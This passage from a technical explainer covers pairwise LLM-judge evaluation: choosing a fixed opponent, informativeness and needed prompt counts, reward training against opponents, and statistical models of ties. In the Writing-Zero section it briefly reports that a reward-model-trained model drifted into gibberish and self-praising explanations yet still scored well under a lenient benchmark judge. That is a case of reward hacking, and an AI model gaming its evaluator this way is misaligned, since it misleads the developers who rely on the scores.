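| Fixed opponent | τ with all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 231 | τ with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
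| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | 5 | .514 |
| o3 Mini | .948 | 6 | .486 |
| Qwen3 32B | .905 | 11 | .581 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | 20 | .448 |
| o3 | .818 | 21 | .324 |

Of the 22 models, o3 was the strongest, Gemma 3 27B was mid-ranked and Llama 4 Maverick was near the bottom. Agreement is highest with mid-ranked opponents and falls with stronger or weaker ones. The evidence is clearest for strong opponents, since using o3 as the opponent gave the worst ranking with all five judges, by either standard. The evidence for weak opponents is less consistent. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick was a good opponent, with agreement of .922.

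The pattern also appeared on AlpacaEval's prompts with 11 older models. The mid-ranked Mixtral 8x22B reached .964, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo .782, and the weak Falcon 40B .600.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a language model wins a share p of n comparisons with the fixed opponent, the standard error of its estimated score is about 1/√(n·p·(1−p)). With 100 prompts, this is 0.20 for a language model that wins half its comparisons and 0.46 for one that wins 5%. A strong opponent pushes most win rates towards zero, where the scores are least precise.

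The choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The difference in τ with the human ranking was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between the best and worst opponents, depending on the judge, and 0.18 between the best and worst judges. These ranges slightly overstate the relative effect of the opponent, because the extremes of 22 opponents will usually lie further apart than the extremes of five judges. The standard deviations are a better guide and are also similar, at about 0.06 across opponents for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.07 across judges.

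A ranking that matches the all-pairs ranking can still differ from the human one, because DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a τ of only .495 with the human ranking. Using Qwen3 32B as the single opponent gave a higher τ, but it was the best of 22 opponents in hindsight, so luck may explain part of its lead.

### Prompts that separate nobody

With o3 as the opponent, the judge preferred o3's completion to every other model's on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If two models' goldfish poems both lose to o3's, the developer can't tell from those results which of the two models is better. Using the weak Llama 4 Maverick as the opponent caused the opposite problem, because nearly every model beat it on many prompts. Results against Gemma 3 27B were spread much more evenly.

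Don-Yehiya and colleagues define a measure called informativeness. A prompt is informative for two models if they receive different verdicts against the opponent. The opponent's informativeness is the share of all combinations of a prompt and a pair of models in which this happens.

A fixed opponent separates the most pairs of models when about half of the models beat it. Suppose the judge gives only wins and losses, and 10 of 21 models beat the opponent on a prompt while 11 lose. Then the two models get different verdicts in 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 possible pairs, or 52%. If 2 models win and 19 lose, the count falls to 38 pairs, or 18%, and if no model wins, it falls to zero.

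Measured informativeness ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3 Mini. It can exceed 52% because the judges used a five-point scale, which treats slight and clear losses as different verdicts. This also explains how o3 could reach 45.5% while winning every comparison on two thirds of the prompts. More informative opponents generally gave rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation. But Gemma 3 27B gave the best ranking with only middling informativeness (57.8%).

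### How many prompts are enough

Uninformative prompts make a benchmark smaller than it looks. Suppose a developer wants to show that A is better than B, using a test that counts only the informative prompts and asks how often A got the better verdict. If the models are equally good, this should happen half the time. Suppose the true figure is 55%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of declaring A better when it is not, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number of informative prompts needed is

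n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 617

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

With o3 as the opponent, only about 45% of prompts are informative, so the benchmark would need 617 / 0.45, or 1,372 prompts, to get 617 informative ones. Even with the best opponent it would need 1,012, which is more than the 750 in the second version of Arena-Hard.

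| Share of informative prompts on which A does better | Informative prompts needed | Total with best opponent (61% informative) | Total with o3 (45% informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

The benchmark is therefore large enough to detect moderate differences but not slight ones. A test that also considers how far apart the two verdicts are would need fewer prompts, but still more than the benchmark has. For an opponent of average informativeness, Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the number at 930 instead of 1,143. By the same formula, a direct comparison without ties could detect a 55% win rate with 617 prompts.

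With most opponents, using more prompts improves agreement with the human ranking. With around 600 prompts, the average fixed-opponent ranking agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the all-pairs ranking did. Rankings that used o3 as the opponent agreed much less well, regardless of the number of prompts.

The researchers first advise avoiding a fixed opponent where possible. With two or three models, a developer can compare every pair without extra work. Some evaluations also have a natural opponent, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, and the win rate against it is then the result of interest. For a full leaderboard, the researchers recommend a mid-ranked opponent, which a developer can find with a small trial. With only 10 prompts and eight models, estimated informativeness correlated with the full results at above 0.91.

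An opponent that is mid-ranked among one year's models will be near the bottom of the next year's, so a leaderboard that keeps the same opponent gradually gets worse at distinguishing between the newest models. Changing the opponent solves this, but the developer then can't compare the old win rates with the new ones without converting them using a statistical model such as Bradley–Terry.

### Turning wins into rewards

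Developers can also train a language model by rewarding it for beating an opponent. Papers on training often call this opponent a "reference", but it is not a reference answer.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes the simplest version as a baseline. For each of 7,500 prompts, the opponent is a text by GPT-4o. The model in training writes several completions, and each receives a reward of 1 if the judge prefers it to GPT-4o's text and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes completions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over five benchmarks rose from 24.3 to 39.9 with this method, and to 35.8 when the model was trained on a judge's marks out of ten instead. For Qwen3 8B, it rose from 54.0 to 67.0 with the opponent and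 to 63.0 with marks.

This kind of training has the same problem as a leaderboard. If all the completions for a prompt lose, or all win, they all have the average reward, which gives the algorithm no basis for favoring any of them. Suppose the model writes eight completions per prompt. If each has a 50% chance of beating the opponent, fewer than 1% of groups will have identical rewards. If the chance is 5%, about 66% of groups will be all losses. If the model improves until the chance is 95%, about 66% will be all wins.

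Huang and colleagues propose a remedy for opponents that are too strong. When no completion in a group wins, their method uses the model's rewrites of its failed attempts, made with the judge's criticisms in view. A successful rewrite replaces one of the failures, so the model has something to learn from in that group. This raised Llama's average from 39.9 to 50.2 and Qwen's from 67.0 to 69.3. The larger gain for the weaker model makes sense if it more often had groups with no wins, but the method also trains the model to rewrite, so the gain may have other causes.

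### Writing-Zero: an opponent from the same batch

An opponent of about the right strength is always available, because the model in training can supply it. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used this idea to train Qwen3-32B-Base on mostly Chinese writing tasks. The model writes a batch of 16 completions for a prompt, and a program picks one at random as the opponent. A judge, which the researchers had trained for writing, compares the batch with it and gives both texts in each comparison a score from 0 to 10. The reward is

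R = +1 if the completion's score is higher than the opponent's, and −1 otherwise.

The opponent improves along with the model, so an average completion always has roughly an even chance of winning. Jia and colleagues first considered using a good completion from an earlier round as the opponent, but rejected the idea because the model would soon write better ones and then learn from comparisons with a weaker text.

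The randomly chosen opponent can still be the best or worst completion in the batch. The researchers therefore discard a batch if the sum of its rewards, ignoring the sign, is more than 0.6 times the number of completions. In a batch of 16, this happens when at least 13 rewards are the same. If the judge could put all the completions in a perfect order, the rule would discard about 40% of batches, so keeping the signal balanced takes a good deal of computation. *Open Rubric System* (2026) notes that later methods in this line rank completions by tournament.

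The researchers compared this method with training on a conventional reward model. They scored the results on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on 211 of their own prompts, using a separate reward model that they had found to agree well with human judgments.

| Model | WritingBench | Researchers' own test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Trained with a conventional reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
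| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The model trained with the conventional reward model had begun to write gibberish, but it still appears to win on WritingBench, whose judge did not penalize the gibberish. It also added long explanations of how well its text met the request, averaging 417 units of length, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero.

The pairwise judge trained the better writer even though it was less accurate than the conventional reward model. On a test of cultural and creative writing, it picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the reward model. This suggests that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs may be a poor guide to how useful a judge will be in training. The two runs also used different kinds of judge and different training algorithms, so the experiment doesn't show that the choice of opponent made the difference.

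Jia and colleagues also applied the method to a model that had already been trained on example texts. In a human evaluation on 166 prompts, the resulting model beat its starting version on 47, lost on 13 and tied on 106. Against the version trained with the conventional reward model, it won on 28, lost on 18 and tied on 120, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

When the opponent comes from the same batch, the rewards can't show progress. The model wins about half of its comparisons throughout training, however much it improves, so the developer needs a separate test.

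### Writing-RL: a text the model must beat

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, instead use opponents that other models wrote in advance. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to write long texts. The judge, Qwen-Plus, compares the model's text with the opponent and the reward is

R = 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

The model's text always comes second in the judge's prompt. The researchers expected the judge to favour the first text, and treated second place as a handicap that would push the model to write better. Using one order also takes half as many judgements as testing each pair in both orders. But whether second place is a handicap depends on the judge. Jia and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the first text in about 60% of cases, while an early version of their own judge favoured the second.

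To see how strong the opponent should be, Lei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against several fixed sets of texts:

| Opponent during training | WritingBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| No further training | 83.71 |
| Texts by the model itself | 86.80 |
| Texts by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Texts by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available text for each prompt | 82.51 |

Training against the best texts made the model worse. Lei and colleagues explain that wins were too rare early on, which made training unstable. Judging errors may also have contributed. Suppose the model's text is better in 2% of cases and the judge picks the wrong text 10% of the time. The judge would then record wins in 11.6% of cases, and about five out of six of the wins the model learned from would be mistakes.

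At the other extreme, the researchers report that the model soon beat its own texts so often that the reward stopped being useful. But the final score was only 0.18 points below the best result, a difference within the variation between evaluation runs. In this experiment, an opponent the model overtook was far less harmful than one it could not beat.

Their full method avoids both problems by ranking several opponent texts for each prompt from weakest to strongest. Training starts with the weakest text, which is usually the model's own. If the model wins, it faces the next stronger text when the prompt reappears. After a tie or a loss, the opponent stays the same. The other texts come from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in ascending order of the scores a separate judge gave them.

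The Qwen model's average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5, and the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.0 to 87.3. The ladder accounts for about half of Qwen's gain, since training on the same opponents in no particular order raised its score to 83.4. A schedule with only two levels of difficulty reached 83.8, but its lead over unordered training is too small to be sure of.

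A single win moves the model up the ladder, and it never moves back down, so one mistaken verdict can leave it facing an opponent that is too strong. The opponent is fixed again once the model reaches the top. If the model learns to beat that last text reliably, it will get the same reward for almost everything it writes, and the developer will have to find a better text.

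## What a tie means

Most analyses count a tie as half a win for each completion. That makes sense if the two completions are equally good. But judges call ties for other reasons too, and some ties come from a program that merges two conflicting verdicts.

### Where ties come from

In the simplest case, a tie means that two outputs are equally good. If two completions of the lease question both reach $7,875 and $4,875 by the same steps, neither is better, so a careful judge should call a tie.

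Sometimes one completion is better but the judge can't tell. Suppose someone changes one adjective in the earnest goldfish poem, and the new word is slightly better. Most readers wouldn't notice and would call it a tie. A coarse scale can also hide a difference. Brocai and Becker also ran their judges on student essays that people had graded from 1 to 6, and in 28.2% of pairs both essays had the same grade. They point out that equal grades mean only that the difference was too small for the scale to express. On these pairs, five of the six language-model judges chose the same essay in both orders 62% to 78% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. The judges were responding to some difference between the essays, though not necessarily one of quality.

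A reader can also see clearly that poem A is warmer and poem B is funnier, and still not know how to weigh warmth against humour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Being unable to compare two things is different from finding them equal. If the poems were exactly equal, fixing one clumsy rhyme in A would make A the better poem. A reader who can't weigh warmth against humour will probably still be unable to choose after the rhyme is fixed.

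Logicians express the difference with the relation "at least as good as". Two things are equal in value if each is at least as good as the other, and a person who can't compare them accepts neither statement. A screen with buttons for A, B and tie has no button for being unable to compare, so the reader will probably press "tie". In some of these cases the reader hasn't thought about the poems for long enough and would prefer one after a second reading.

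Two completions can also be equally bad. If both completions of the lease question charge the full $21,000 to 2023, a judge will call a tie, and the record will look the same as it would for two correct answers. Rho and Lee let their annotators reject every candidate, an option that would distinguish these cases.

Finally, a developer's program can record a tie when the judge never declared one. This happens when the judge compares the pair in both orders and picks the first completion each time, so A and B each win once. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts such pairs as ties, which is common practice.

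Suppose the judge compares completions A and B in both orders, scoring each and adding a bonus b to the one that comes first. A wins in both orders only if its score is more than b above B's. If the gap is smaller than b, each completion wins when it comes first, and the program records a tie. A tie therefore means that the completions are close if b is small, but it can hide an obvious difference if b is large.

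Brocai and Becker's results on school texts include both cases. GPT-5.4-mini changed its choice on 34% of the quarter of pairs closest in difficulty and on only 4% of the quarter furthest apart. Gemma-3-4B changed its choice on 91% of the closest quarter and 54% of the furthest, so many of its ties involve texts that teachers found clearly different in difficulty.

### Luce's cups of coffee

If A ties with B and B ties with C, A may still not tie with C. Economists traditionally assumed that indifference, the absence of a preference either way, carries over from one pair to the next. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, the mathematical psychologist Luce (1956) argued that it doesn't, because people can't detect every difference in value.

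Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's example showing that indifference is not transitive. Someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups, the first with one cube's worth of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more, up to five cubes' worth in the last. They can't taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so they are indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

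The person may have a slight preference between neighbouring cups but fail to notice it, in which case true equality of value is still transitive. This possibility makes little difference for verdicts, because a verdict records what the judge noticed.

Luce called the resulting pattern of preferences a semiorder. Each item has a value u, and there is a threshold δ, the smallest difference that matters:

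A beats B if and only if u(A) > u(B) + δ

Two items tie if neither beats the other. Suppose poems A, B and C have values of 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold for one poem to beat another is a gap of 1.5. A ties with B and B ties with C, because both gaps are 1, but A beats C, because that gap is 2. The judge applied the same rule to the same values in all three comparisons.

Suzuki also gives the conditions that a finite set of verdicts must meet to fit this rule, which Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958:

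1. Nothing beats itself.
2. If W beats X and Y beats Z, then W beats Z or Y beats X.
3. If W beats X and X beats Y, then any other item Z either loses to W or beats Y.

The third condition holds because W must be more than two thresholds above Y, so no Z can be within one threshold of both.

Wins in a semiorder are still transitive. If A beats B and B beats C, then A is more than two thresholds above C, so A beats C. A judge that follows the rule therefore never produces a cycle of wins, and never calls A and C tied in this case.

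Comparisons with a third item can also reveal a difference between two tied items. If A and B tie, but A beats C and B only ties with C, then A must have the higher value. In the coffee example, the person can't taste the difference between two neighbouring cups, but another cup in the row tastes different from one of them and not from the other.

### When intransitive ties count as errors

Some measures of a judge's consistency count "A ties with B, B ties with C, A beats C" as an error. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this and traces most of the violations it finds to ties. Such a measure assumes that a tie means equality, so a judge that calls a tie when the difference falls below a threshold will fail it even if its verdicts never vary.

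The failure rate can be high. Suppose five poems have values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge notices only gaps larger than 1. In three of the ten possible sets of three poems (1-2-3, 2-3-4 and 3-4-5), the outer two poems differ noticeably while both tie with the middle one, so the judge's failure rate would be 30%.

Brocai and Becker looked for this pattern in their judges' verdicts on school texts and student essays, counting a changed choice as a tie. They found it in 3.6% to 29.3% of all groups of three texts, depending on the judge and the type of text, and found no cycles. They argue that the pattern can be valid, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one.

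A careless judge can also produce intransitive ties, but it should make errors that a threshold can't explain too. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B tied on 78% of pairs. If those ties and the winners of the other pairs were random, about 40% of groups would have intransitive ties. In about 6%, A would beat B and B would beat C, but A and C would tie. The actual figures were 27.2% and 0.0%. We would expect this from a judge with a high threshold or, equivalently, one with a large bonus for the first text.

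Many people, especially economists, have long treated full transitivity as a requirement of rationality, and by that standard such a judge is irrational. The best-known argument for the requirement is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each exchange to a preferred stamp, so a dealer can repeat the cycle of trades forever. This does not work on the coffee drinker, who has no reason to pay to exchange one cup for another that tastes the same.

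A weaker version might work, in which the drinker accepts 400 free exchanges, each for a cup that tastes the same as the one before, and then pays to get the first cup back. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man wears a device with 1,001 settings and gets $10,000 each time he turns it up by one. No single step makes a noticeable difference to his pain, but he may eventually reach settings so painful that he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero.

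Developers could make the same mistake by repeatedly replacing a model with a cheaper one that ties with it. Each replacement would look harmless, but the last model could clearly lose to the first. To avoid this, developers can compare each candidate with the original model as well as the latest one. The tie verdicts needn't change, since they correctly record that the judge could not tell each model from the next.

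### Ties in Arena votes

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied what ties mean when people vote on models. A leaderboard that updates ratings after every vote treats a tie as evidence that the two models are equally strong, so it moves their ratings closer together. Under the Elo system, the update is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

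where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. A model rated 1500 has an expected result of 0.64 against a model rated 1400. If they tie and K is 10, the stronger model loses 1.4 points and the weaker one gains 1.4.

The researchers used three sets of votes from Arena. LMArena has 106,000 votes on 55 text models, SearchArena has 24,000 on 13 models that search for information, and VisionArena has 30,000 on 17 models that can read images. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in each set are ties.

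The researchers went through the votes in the order people cast them. Before each vote, they predicted a win, a loss or a tie from the current ratings, and afterwards they updated the ratings. They predicted a tie when the two models' chances of winning were close enough, and chose the cut-off using the first 5% of votes. Then they repeated the process without updating the ratings after ties, but still predicted every vote, including the ties.

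They did this with four rating systems: Elo, an online version of Bradley–Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill. The last two also track how uncertain each rating is. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on two of the datasets and the average relative gain across all three.

| Rating system | SearchArena, all updates | SearchArena, ties ignored | VisionArena, all updates | VisionArena, ties ignored | Average relative gain |
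|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.94 | 45.03 | 42.80 | 45.07 | 3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry | 46.28 | 47.29 | 46.96 | 47.46 | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 46.95 | 47.91 | 46.88 | 47.03 | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.86 | 46.90 | 47.17 | 47.45 | 0.5% |

Ignoring ties improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and rating system. The gains are small, about one percentage point at most for three of the four systems on these two datasets, but they are hard to explain as a side effect of the design. The researchers had chosen the cut-off to suit the version that included ties, which worked against their own hypothesis. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so using less data doesn't explain the result. Predictions of ties also improved, whatever the cut-off, so the ratings did not get better at predicting winners by getting worse at predicting ties.

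To find out what does produce ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts of 3,000 LMArena votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other votes were ties, a ratio of 1.37 would mean 48% on the easiest prompts. Ties were about as common as usual at most other levels, but voters were more likely to pick a winner on the most subjective prompts.

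Across all 106,000 votes, ties were about equally common whatever the gap between the two models' ratings, except in the largest tenth of gaps, where they were 4% to 11% less likely. Tang and colleagues conclude that a tie depends more on the prompt than on whether the models are equally strong.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because large rating gaps don't reduce ties much in theory either. A standard tie formula in which equal models tie on a third of their votes predicts only 3% fewer ties at a gap of 100 Elo points and 10% fewer at 200. If most gaps in the data were below 200 points, the formula would predict a nearly flat pattern. The findings on easy and objective prompts don't have this problem, although they depend on GPT-4.1's ratings of a fairly small sample.

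### What the votes say about two completions

The study is about whether a tie is evidence that two models are equally strong. It doesn't show that voters misjudged the completions they compared. If two models both answer that Paris is the capital of France, the completions are equally good and a tie is the right verdict, but it is almost no evidence of which model would write the better poem. Ties on easy, objective prompts probably often occur because the completions are equally good.

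Voters called fewer ties on highly subjective prompts. We might expect more if they often called ties because they couldn't weigh different strengths against each other. Tang and colleagues suggest that creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. People may prefer one of two poems about goldfish even if they find it hard to justify their choice.

Ties were not significantly more common on the hardest prompts, where both models are most likely to fail. This is some evidence that shared failure is not a major cause of ties. But voters may not notice when an answer to a hard prompt is wrong, and the analysis puts all ties in one category, so it can't separate "both good" from "both bad". To find out why a particular comparison was a tie, a developer would have to read the completions or ask the voter.

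### Allowing or forbidding ties

Forbidding ties can help detect small differences in quality, because a judge who notices no difference may still guess better than chance. Suppose readers who would have called a tie pick the slightly better poem 55% of the time when they have to choose. In 1,000 forced choices, the better poem would win about 550, which is unlikely to be luck. Allowing ties would lose that information. The benefit depends on having many readers or many prompts, because a language model judge with fixed settings may give the same answer each time it compares the same pair.

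The drawback of forced choices is that they don't show how often judges have no preference. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model of pairwise verdicts. Suppose 60% of forced choices favour A and 40% favour B. This could mean that 60% of judges prefer A and 40% prefer B. It could also mean that 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B, and the other half have no preference but split 60/40 when forced to choose. Collecting more forced choices can't show which explanation is true.

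They also simulated 1,000 comparisons in which a fifth of the pairs were true ties. When the simulated judges could call a tie, the estimated probability of a tie settled close to the true value. When they had to choose A or B at random for each tie instead, the estimate was about 10 percentage points too low at the end. A tie in this work can mean ambiguity as well as equality, so allowing ties shows how often judges have no clear preference but not why.

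If a judge has no real preference but must choose, it will base its choice on something else, such as the outputs' position or length. Swapping the order of the outputs reveals only choices based on position.

Judges that can call a tie don't necessarily do so too often. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs, could answer A, B or tie, and called a tie on only 3.9% of them. It had also scored each completion separately from 0 to 100, but used only about 20 different scores, so many pairs tied. In 3,662 of those tied pairs, the study's own standard favoured one completion. When GPT-5 compared these pairs directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases, so it could usually detect a difference that didn't show in its scores.

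Arena's voters call ties about ten times as often. They see different prompts and models, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to tell judges exactly when to call a tie. Judges told to "call a tie if you would be equally happy to receive either answer" would produce a very different tie rate from judges told to "call a tie only if the answers are the same in every important respect".

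For most evaluations it seems better to allow ties and to ask separately whether each completion is acceptable, which distinguishes two good answers from two bad ones. Developers who use an order swap should also keep both original verdicts. They can count a changed choice as a tie later, but if they save only "tie", nobody can tell whether the judge saw no difference or picked whichever completion came first both times. A forced choice is more reasonable when someone has to pick one completion anyway, since choosing wrongly between two nearly equal completions does little harm.

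## Models that give ties a probability

The Bradley–Terry model assigns probability only to "A wins" and "B wins", so a developer who has collected ties must change either the data or the model. Most change the data by discarding the ties, picking a winner for each at random, or counting every tie as half a win for each side.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose A beats B in 32 comparisons, loses 8 and ties 32. Dropping the ties gives A a lead of 32 to 8, or four to one. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives 48 to 24, or two to one. Picking a winner at random for each tie also gives about two to one. Edwards (2025) uses these numbers in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a paper on rating chess players, where the same problem is much older.

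### Discarded ties, random winners and half wins

Discarding ties is common in DPO training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, cite the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs with a clearly better response and dropped pairs whose responses were similar. The developers of Qwen2 avoided close pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt and training on the best and the worst, according to a reward model.

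Training data can also record ties as wins. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Two answers about the career of the dancer Ninette de Valois contain nearly the same facts, and GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. The dataset still lists one as preferred, so DPO will train the model to favour it.

Counting a tie as half a win changes the training loss. For a tie, the developer averages the usual losses for the two possible winners:

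loss for a tie = −½ ln P(A beats B) − ½ ln P(B beats A)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.81 when they are 1 apart (the average of 0.31 and 1.31), and 1.13 when they are 2 apart. It is lowest when the scores are equal, so training pulls them together. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version called soft labels, in which a tie counts as 50% of a win, and the developer might count a faint preference as 65% and a strong one as 95%.

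Giving each tie a random winner produces the same loss on average as counting it as half a win for each output, because each output is equally likely to be chosen. But each random winner trains the model to score one output above the other, and a large model can memorize these choices. Counting ties as half wins avoids this, so it seems better whenever the developer knows which pairs tied.

A model that counts a tie as half a win for each side cannot predict ties, because it assigns probability only to a win for A or a win for B. A developer who wants to know how often two language models will tie needs a different formula.

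### Rao and Kupper's threshold

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed a model that gives ties a probability. They started from a reading of the Bradley–Terry model in which the judge perceives A's score minus B's with some random error, and picks A if the perceived difference is above zero. If the error follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one with heavier tails, the Bradley–Terry formula gives exactly the chance of picking A.

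Rao and Kupper kept the random error and added a threshold α. The judge picks A only if the perceived gap is above α, picks B only if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB − α)))

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rB − rA − α)))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A beats B) − P(B beats A)

This is Luce's threshold with noise added, so a small difference makes a tie more likely but not certain.

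It helps to rewrite the formula with strengths. If the strength of an item is λ = exp(r), and θ = exp(α), then

P(A beats B) = λA / (λA + θ·λB)

so A has to beat an opponent whose strength is multiplied by θ. The same handicap applies to B. When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula is Bradley–Terry again. Two equal items each win with probability 1/(1 + θ) and tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1).

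Chen and colleagues set θ to 3, so that equal items tie half the time and each win a quarter of the time. The threshold α is then ln 3, or about 1.10. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.10)) ≈ 48% and B with probability 1/(1 + exp(2.10)) ≈ 11%. They tie about 42% of the time (the percentages add up to 101% because of rounding).

### Davidson's geometric mean

Roger Davidson proposed the main alternative in 1970, starting from two requirements instead of a story about perception. The first is a version of Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. A tie button is another option, so adding it should leave the ratio of wins to losses alone:

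P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = λA / λB

Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. These requirements are enough to derive the model. By the first, the win probabilities are c·λA and c·λB for some number c. By the second, the tie probability is 2ν·c·√(λA·λB), where ν sets how common ties are. The three must add up to 1, which fixes c:

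P(A beats B) = λA / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λA·λB))

P(tie) = 2ν√(λA·λB) / (λA + λB + 2ν√(λA·λB))

When the two strengths are equal, the chance of a tie is ν/(1 + ν), so Chen and colleagues set ν to 1 to make it one half. Some papers leave out the factor of 2 before ν, so the same setting there is ν = 2. At a score gap of 1, λA is 2.72 times λB. If λB is 1, the denominator is 2.72 + 1 + 2 × 1.65 = 7.02, and the probabilities are 39% for A, 47% for a tie and 14% for B.

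| Score gap | Davidson: win / tie / loss | Wins per loss | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 1.0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 39% / 47% / 14% | 2.7 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 53% / 39% / 7% | 7.4 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 16.5 |
| 3 | 67% / 30% / 3% | 20.1 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 53.3 |

Only Davidson's model keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of strengths. Under Rao and Kupper's model, adding a tie button increases the stronger item's lead among decided comparisons. This is plausible because judges would use the button for close comparisons, which the weaker item would often have won. A developer could test which model fits better by showing the same pairs to judges with and without a tie button.

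Edwards points out that Davidson's model with ν = 1 is equivalent to making two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, each with half the score gap. An item wins if it wins both comparisons, and the result is a tie if each item wins one. At a score gap of 1, A wins each comparison with probability 0.622, so A wins both with probability 0.622² ≈ 39%, and the result is a tie 47% of the time.

An order swap works this way if the program counts conflicting verdicts as a tie. If the two verdicts are independent and the judge has no position bias, Davidson's model with ν = 1 describes the merged verdicts exactly, and equally good completions tie half the time. Position bias raises that rate, while an unbiased judge that tends to repeat its verdict lowers it.

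### How much a tie says about strength

Davidson's first requirement implies that when A and B are the only competitors, the best estimate of their strength ratio is A's wins divided by its losses, however many ties there are. In the example of 32 wins, 8 losses and 32 ties, the ratio is 4, as if the developer had discarded the ties. The table compares this record with one that has the same number of points and no ties.

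| Treatment of ties | Strength ratio from 48 wins, 24 losses, no ties | From 32 wins, 8 losses, 32 ties |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Half win each | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Edwards finds this undesirable, following an earlier criticism by the statistician H. A. David. If most games between two players are ties, that seems like evidence that the players are close in strength. Edwards would first estimate the strengths, counting each tie as half a win for each player, and then fit the parameter for how common ties are.

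This is persuasive for chess, but whether it is for language models depends on why the judge called the ties. Tang and colleagues found that Arena ties depend more on the prompt than on the gap between the models, which is a point in favour of the Davidson model, at least for a single pair.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain that Davidson's model uses only two quantities from the data: each item's wins plus half its ties, and the total number of ties. If every item meets every other equally often, the estimated strengths come out in the same order as a points table with 2 points for a win and 1 for a tie, whatever the value of ν. Counting each tie as half a win in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives the same order, so a developer who compares all pairs on the same prompts and only wants a ranking gains nothing from using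 Davidson's model instead.

Rao and Kupper's model can rank an item with fewer points above one with more. Edwards found the same flaw in a revision meant to fix Davidson's model by basing strengths on points instead of wins.

### Forced choices and shrunken gaps

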